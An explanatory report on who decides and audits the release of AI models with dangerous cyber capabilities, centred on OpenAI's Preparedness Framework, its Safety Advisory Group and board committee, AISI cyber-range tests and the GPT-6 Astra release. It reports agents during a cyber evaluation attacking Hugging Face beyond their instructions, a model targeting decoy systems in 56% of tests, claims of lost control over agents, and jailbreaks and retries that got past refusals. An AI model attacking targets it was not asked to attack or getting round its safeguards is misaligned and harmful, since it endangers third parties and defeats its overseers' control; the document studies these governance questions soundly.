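# Who decides whether AI companies release models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and how those decisions are audited

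## What does a company decide when it releases a model with dangerous cyber capabilities?

An AI company releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the company. For most models, the decision is largely commercial and involves questions such as whether the product works, what to charge, and when a rival will launch. If the model can break into computer systems, the decision is also about safety. In 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each trained models whose hacking abilities they judged too risky to offer to everyone without restriction. People at each company then had to decide who could use those models, and in what form.

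A cyber capability is a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, write exploits for them, or carry out attacks on computer systems. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never meant to allow, such as read private files or take over the machine. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers most prize zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the makers do not yet know about and so have not repaired.

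These abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both defence and attack. A security engineer at a hospital may ask a model to look for flaws in the patient-record software so that she can repair them. A criminal who plans to hold the records to ransom can type the same request and would receive the same answer. Even a working exploit can help defenders, since it proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first.

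*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to limit dangerous cyber help from Fable 5, a model it offers to the public. Smaller automated systems, called classifiers, check users' requests. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, including those to find vulnerabilities, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate people with legitimate work, and an update in June 2026 led to more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Any choice about what to block will deny help to some defenders or give it to some attackers.

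### How capable the models have become

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before their launch. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could handle cyber tasks that would take a human expert about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models it tested afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had time horizons well above both trends.

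The exact rate is not very reliable because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview also solved all six in every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The direction is more certain, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out.

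AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small corporate network with weak defences and a 32-step attack path. In spring 2026 a version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, on a range that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2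 Astra's median run time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026).

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no security team responding. A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer-security agency, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). AISI nonetheless regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

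The missing safeguards matter less for a release decision than they might seem to, because a company has to know what the model can do without safeguards before it can judge how much they must prevent. The missing defenders matter more, because Zero Energy does not show how often a watchful security team would have caught the intrusion. There is even less evidence from real attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but the number of reports can also rise because of public attention.

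### The choices between yes and no

A company that finds these abilities in a new model has several options. The last column of the table assumes that the model runs on computers the company controls.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can change later |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Everyone | Safeguards, individual accounts, access as a whole |
| General release with cyber functions blocked | Everyone, for other work | How much to block |
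| Trusted access | Vetted users, such as security defenders | Who is on the list and what each may do |
| Internal deployment only | The company's own staff and systems | Whether to release at all |
| Delay | Nobody outside, for now | The date and the conditions |
| Withdrawal | Nobody outside, after a period of use | Whether to restore access |

Companies combine safeguards that block dangerous uses with trusted access for vetted users. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI announced a similar split for GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), with the advanced cyber functions reserved at first for a group of testers and later for users of the Daybreak Blue programme. Blocking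 fails when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. With trusted access, the risk is that the vetting lets in the wrong person or a thief takes over an approved account.

OpenAI first delayed Astra. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level in its safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place. This condition raises the question of who has the authority to declare that the company has met it.

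A government order can also lead a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said several weaker models could also find them. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls.

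### Why a company cannot take back published weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because customers never had the model itself. A model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the company controls or rents, and users send requests and get answers. The company can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve its filters or switch the service off.

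Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Hospitals can then keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can study how the model works. But the developer permanently gives up control over how the model is used, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody monitors them. A published model can retain its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, by trying again a few times.

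A company can stop further use of a hosted model by switching it off, but users keep any exploits they have already built with it. A thief who copied the weights could also keep using the model, with the same access as if the company had published them. The stricter controls that OpenAI described for higher-capability models in August 2026 included stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

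A company that withholds a model can keep its capabilities out of general circulation only until open-weight models match them. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months of 2025. It warned that this finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks abilities comparable to those seen in Zero Energy may appear in open-weight models in 2027. If the gap holds, withholding a model gives defenders some months to repair their systems. That time helps little unless defenders can use it, which is the case for giving them trusted access early.

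### Decisions before any customer has the model

A model with strong cyber capabilities can do harm before the company releases it. OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model acting on its own outside its instructions, and notes that the second kind can also happen during development. AI agents running a cyber evaluation had recently compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

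Afterwards OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation, with decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests where it was instructed to develop exploits. This is OpenAI's own figure and comes from a simulation, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But it shows that a model may attack something nobody asked it to attack, which can happen as easily on a researcher's machine as on a customer's.

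A company makes some decisions months before a launch, such as whether to continue training, which employees may use the model, and whether it may access the internet during a test. Research managers may make these decisions as part of their routine work. If the company's rules require approval only for release, risks from training, internal use and testing may build up before anyone with the authority to stop the model has looked at it.

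### Who holds which right

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that "we" concluded the model was at the Critical level, "we" delayed parts of its development, and "we" believe the safeguards suffice. The paper names no person or committee as the decision-maker, and Anthropic wrote about Fable 5 in the same way. Finding out who "we" refers to requires identifying who holds each decision right. A decision right is the recognised authority to recommend, approve, veto, delay or reverse a decision, which is more than a right to be informed of it.

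Suppose a company called Marlow has trained a model, Finch, that finds unknown flaws in well-protected software. Marlow's board of directors oversees the company and can appoint or dismiss its chief executive. The board has delegated safety matters to a board committee, a few directors who can study them more closely than the full board can. The chief executive is also the accountable executive for releases, the named officer who answers for the decision regardless of who prepared it. An internal audit team, made up of employees, checks whether Marlow follows its own rules. The team reports to the board so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings.

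The head of testing prepares the evidence on what Finch can do, how often testers got past the safeguards, and what nobody had time to test. She has no authority to decide on the release, but she has a good deal of influence because few others will see the raw results. A safety group of senior staff reads her file and recommends trusted access for 200 security teams. The chief executive prefers a general release with the cyber functions blocked, and under Marlow's rules he may approve one against the group's advice.

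Two others can still delay or block the release. The head of security may delay any release by up to 14 days, and she does, because a tester has just found a jailbreak. The board committee may veto the release, but it lets it go ahead after reading the file and learning that engineers have fixed the jailbreak. Marlow tells its sales department and a government testing body the launch date, which neither can change. Three weeks later, the engineer on night duty sees Finch helping someone attack a water company and suspends all access without consulting the chief executive, because the rules give the engineer on duty the right to reverse a release in an emergency. Internal audit, which had no say in these decisions, later checks whether each person had the right to act as they did.

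Who can stop a release depends on the exact wording of Marlow's rules. The safety group can only make recommendations. If the chief executive had followed ten in a row, the group might appear to have a veto, but the chief executive could still reject the next one. The committee may veto a release, but its approval isn't required, so Finch can go out if the members fail to meet or receive the file at midnight before the launch. If the rules required their approval, Finch would be held back in either case. The head of security effectively has a veto if she can renew her 14-day delay without limit, but only a right to be heard if the chief executive can waive it.

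## Who can approve or stop a release at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision to release a model. A group of senior staff advises him, and a committee of the nonprofit board that controls the company can stop the release. The chief executive's role comes from OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change. The committee's power is harder for OpenAI to change because it was one of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general let the company restructure in 2025.

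OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a trial version in December 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), a Preparedness team would test models and write reports, a new Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would review the reports, leadership would decide, and the board of directors could veto the decision. OpenAI published version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025 and does not appear to have published a newer version.

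Version 2 covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI relies on its other safety measures for harms far below that level, such as a ransomware attack that closes one hospital.

### From test results to a recommendation

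OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as AI agents that only staff will use if they go substantially beyond earlier systems. A big change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can trigger a new review. If it is unclear whether a model needs review, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

Testers begin with automated evaluations. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each evaluation has a threshold score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

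The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include work by human experts or tests by an outside organisation. It considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores, so it can correct for a badly designed test, but two groups could reach different conclusions from the same report.

A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. Staff list how the proposed release could lead to severe harm, match each risk with safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend release if it finds that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, or it can ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend better ones or a different kind of release, such as one to fewer users. It also considers what other companies have already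 released. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in some cases if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

When the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, it is supposed to propose a way forward and cannot simply advise against release. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. But the SAG could ask for safeguards that would take a year to build, which would amount to advising against release for that year.

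### The High and Critical levels

Version 2 has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. For cyber capabilities, the two levels work as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations | Finds zero-days of every severity and builds working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems, without human help; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
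| What OpenAI must have during development | Security controls for the model; safeguards against the model acting on its own before large-scale internal deployment | Security controls and safeguards that meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans a release |
| What OpenAI must have before release | Safeguards against misuse that meet a High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |

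Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could reach the High level. OpenAI also announced an advisory Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders.

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it had not yet written the standard for Critical safeguards. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified that standard. OpenAI said it had no such model and expected to update the framework again before reaching that level.

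The instruction sets a strict condition for continuing work, but OpenAI decides when that condition is met. Version 2 does not specify how demanding the standard must be, whether OpenAI must publish it, or whether anyone outside the company must approve it. As with releases, the SAG makes a recommendation on changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. So a chief executive who wants to continue development can also approve the standard that allows it. OpenAI still has to write a standard, which employees and outsiders who see it can criticise.

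It is also unclear when the halt begins, because tests may leave a model's level uncertain, as they did with Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made only a preliminary assessment and had not classified the model as Critical. The company paused only the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, rather than halting all development.

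### What the chief executive can decide alone

Appendix B of version 2 gives "all final decisions" to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as one person, either the chief executive or someone he designates. These decisions include whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but it does not promise to name the person who decided.

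The SAG cannot block a release. Leadership may decide without its participation, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning delay a decision by prolonging its deliberations. This rule is sensible because an advisory group could otherwise gain a veto by failing to meet. But it also allows the chief executive to approve a release before the SAG has finished reviewing it, even though the SAG must review every release the framework covers.

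Version 2 leaves unclear whether the chief executive can also overrule the SAG on a model's capability level. The SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but if "all final decisions" includes that determination, the chief executive could reject a finding that a model is Critical, and the duty to stop would not take effect. Otherwise, the SAG would have more than an advisory role, because its finding alone would trigger that duty.

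Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew, and the chair makes the final decision when the group needs one. An adviser the chief executive trusts may find it easier to tell him bad news, but a member who wants another term has a reason not to object too often.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the relevant reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and may report suspected violations. Some employees could therefore find out if the chief executive went against the SAG, which could discourage him from doing so without a good reason but would not stop him.

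If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with Leadership on an immediate response. This speeds up the advice but does not let lower-ranking employees switch a model off. Training guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 come closer to an emergency stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed alert system that would contact the person on call and automatically pause the affected run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and do not apply to a model that customers are already using.

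### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the chief executive's decisions. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who therefore helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

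Version 2 of the framework describes the committee's powers more cautiously. The SSC can review decisions and require reports from Leadership, but the power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to "the Board." The committee may therefore have needed the full board's support to overturn a launch decision, even though OpenAI had earlier described the two as exercising this oversight together.

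OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed the basis of the committee's power. OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn money for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and both decided not to oppose it, subject to conditions.

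Under Delaware's conditions, the SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit's board, with the power "to oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology. The committee can also stop the release of a new product, according to the attorney general's statement as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). To limit overlap between the two boards, the state required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That deadline fell in late October 2026.

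The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the state's conditions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. The most important, in its view, is that the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

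JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists two further conditions that support the committee. Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance. The chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the SAG, but those changes cannot remove the committee's power to stop a release.

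Even so, version 2 does not require the SSC's consent before launch, so the SSC, like Marlow's committee, has to act in time if it wants to stop a release. Version 2 also sets no deadline for giving the SSC the evidence. It provides only for "visibility into processes" and any reports the SSC requires.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The lack of a public confrontation is weaker evidence than he suggests. Outsiders might never have heard if the committee had obtained stronger safeguards before a launch, or if executives had held a model back because they expected an objection. But the public cannot tell a committee with that kind of influence from one that always agrees.

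### Who prepares the evidence

The chief executive and the committee can't run the cyber tests themselves, so they depend on the people who write the reports. Under the 2023 version of the framework, the Preparedness team wrote them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report on 17 August in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, without first asking OpenAI for comment.

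OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff now lead the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether they still form a Preparedness team.

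Version 2 does not settle the dispute, because it does not specify which team must write the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. OpenAI could reorganise the work without breaking this part of its rules, but the change could affect the quality of the evidence. A cyber specialist who works closely with the engineers building the model may understand it better than a separate team would, but may also find it harder to write a report that delays their launch, especially if they share a manager.

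Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does, since all three research leaders report to her. Under Appendix B, the SAG oversees the framework together with "the safety organization leader". If that is Jain, she manages the people who prepare the evidence and also helps oversee how the company uses it. The SAG can seek an independent expert's opinion as a check on her staff's work, but version 2 does not require it to.

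### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

On 18 August 2026, the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports more mildly that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework. The measures OpenAI announced at the same time concerned monitoring, security and training.

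There is no sign that OpenAI had published the new version by mid-November. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave, and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has mentioned other frameworks that are easy to confuse with the new version. In September it was working on one to codify its training practices, and in November a spokesperson referred to one for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

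OpenAI therefore does not seem to have publicly updated the framework before a model became Critical, as it had expected to. By September it had concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI may have written a Critical standard in an internal document, which would satisfy the wording of version 2. But in that case outsiders could not check whether the standard existed before work on the model continued.

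In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It uses three cyber tiers and defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical. It also covers less severe harms, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds further safeguards. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

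The document mostly refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The main addition concerns the EU, where the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there, oversees systemic risk. But the framework does not expressly give that board the power to block a launch.

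OpenAI described its process again on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside users get access. These reviews could close part of the gap left by rules that focus on release. But the company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas version 2 of the framework makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every release it covers.

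The word "may" could mean that SAG review has become optional, but it more plausibly reflects the wider scope of the new process, since OpenAI has not announced that it is dropping Appendix B. OpenAI might not need its most senior safety group for every decision about a model in an isolated test environment. But the post does not make clear which decisions must go to the SAG, or whether every launch still must.

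A lawsuit may reveal more about how OpenAI uses these rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which press reports date to 16 November, names the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

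## How did OpenAI decide to release a model at its highest cyber risk level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cyber capability. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The company had faced a similar decision at a lower risk level in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned as its next major release.

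### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI was unsure how dangerous its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex was. Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February. OpenAI was more cautious in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards published at launch. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High.

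OpenAI chose to release the model with the safeguards against misuse that a High rating requires, rather than hold it back or rate it below High and release it with weaker protection. According to its *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal credentials. Automated monitors also sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. Security professionals could apply for trusted access.

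These measures mainly guard against malicious users. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by leaving out safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues something its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive its users, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

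OpenAI replied that the group had misread the Preparedness Framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet that second condition.

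The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading more than OpenAI's. Version 2 calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, and it does not make them conditional on the model's autonomy. OpenAI's condition is reasonable, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own. But OpenAI stated the condition explicitly only when it released the first model the rule applied to.

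OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cyber skill. It treated the model's cyber skill as High because it could not rule out that level. Under the same test for autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards unless it could rule out long-range autonomy.

Even so, the wording does not prove a breach. The duty concerns large-scale use inside the company, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI's staff used the model on that scale without adequate safeguards. The public dispute also does not reveal who approved OpenAI's interpretation. Altman announced the rating, but that does not establish that he decided to release the model.

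### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

Misalignment became a more pressing concern in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company had turned off its production safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened. Safety experts then renewed the earlier criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported their view that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines.

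The incident did not involve Astra, but it changed the conditions under which OpenAI could finish Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes two pauses. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

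Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said staff could not continue their workloads until the workloads met the new requirements, and that the pause would last "as long as it takes to get there".

OpenAI also gave staff below the chief executive more responsibility for stopping dangerous work. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

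A pause of this kind can stop a training run or a test and delay a launch, but it does not determine whether customers get the model. Forlini writes that an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time over safety. OpenAI's written accounts describe narrower pauses, which left some Astra work running.

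### The four weeks before Astra's release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that, the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause. Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many Astra workloads. |
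| 28 August | Restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its advanced cyber functions restricted. |

OpenAI first reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then asked its own specialists to test Astra on widely used, well-protected software. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research.

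OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and, after 29 hours, had a working way to break out of the browser's protections. The specialists then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to gain privileges it should not have had on a protected operating system.

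Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite, according to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to keep Astra at High, since the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes only a few successes of its own. It chose Critical instead, which brought more obligations and delayed the release, so it is unlikely that OpenAI understated the model's cyber capabilities to release it sooner. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a model with those capabilities.

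### What OpenAI released, and who approved it

OpenAI limited who could use Astra's advanced functions. The public version could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The first testers to get the advanced functions included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

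The standard safeguards keep ordinary users from getting most of Astra's help with proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits with those safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme through which vetted defenders were to get access later.

Restricting access had a commercial cost, because OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defenders' work and tasks unrelated to security.

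The system card comes closer than OpenAI's other public statements to identifying who approved the release. OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This matches the procedure in version 2 of the framework.

OpenAI did not say whether "leadership" here meant Altman or someone he had designated. It called the safeguards sufficient but did not publish the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group attached conditions or whether any member disagreed. Glaese and another OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, explained the launch to reporters, but neither claimed to have made the decision. Neither the 1 September announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the Safety and Security Committee,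 which could have stopped the release. The committee may have reviewed the evidence and not objected, or it may have had little involvement.

OpenAI had told the US government of the delay, but nothing suggests that it needed the government's consent. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

### How strong the safeguards were

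In OpenAI's most widely quoted result, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests came from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models had written to get past GPT models' safeguards. OpenAI gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for Astra and five for Sol, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much better Astra would do against new attacks, because many of the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public version, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of harmful requests that would succeed in ordinary use.

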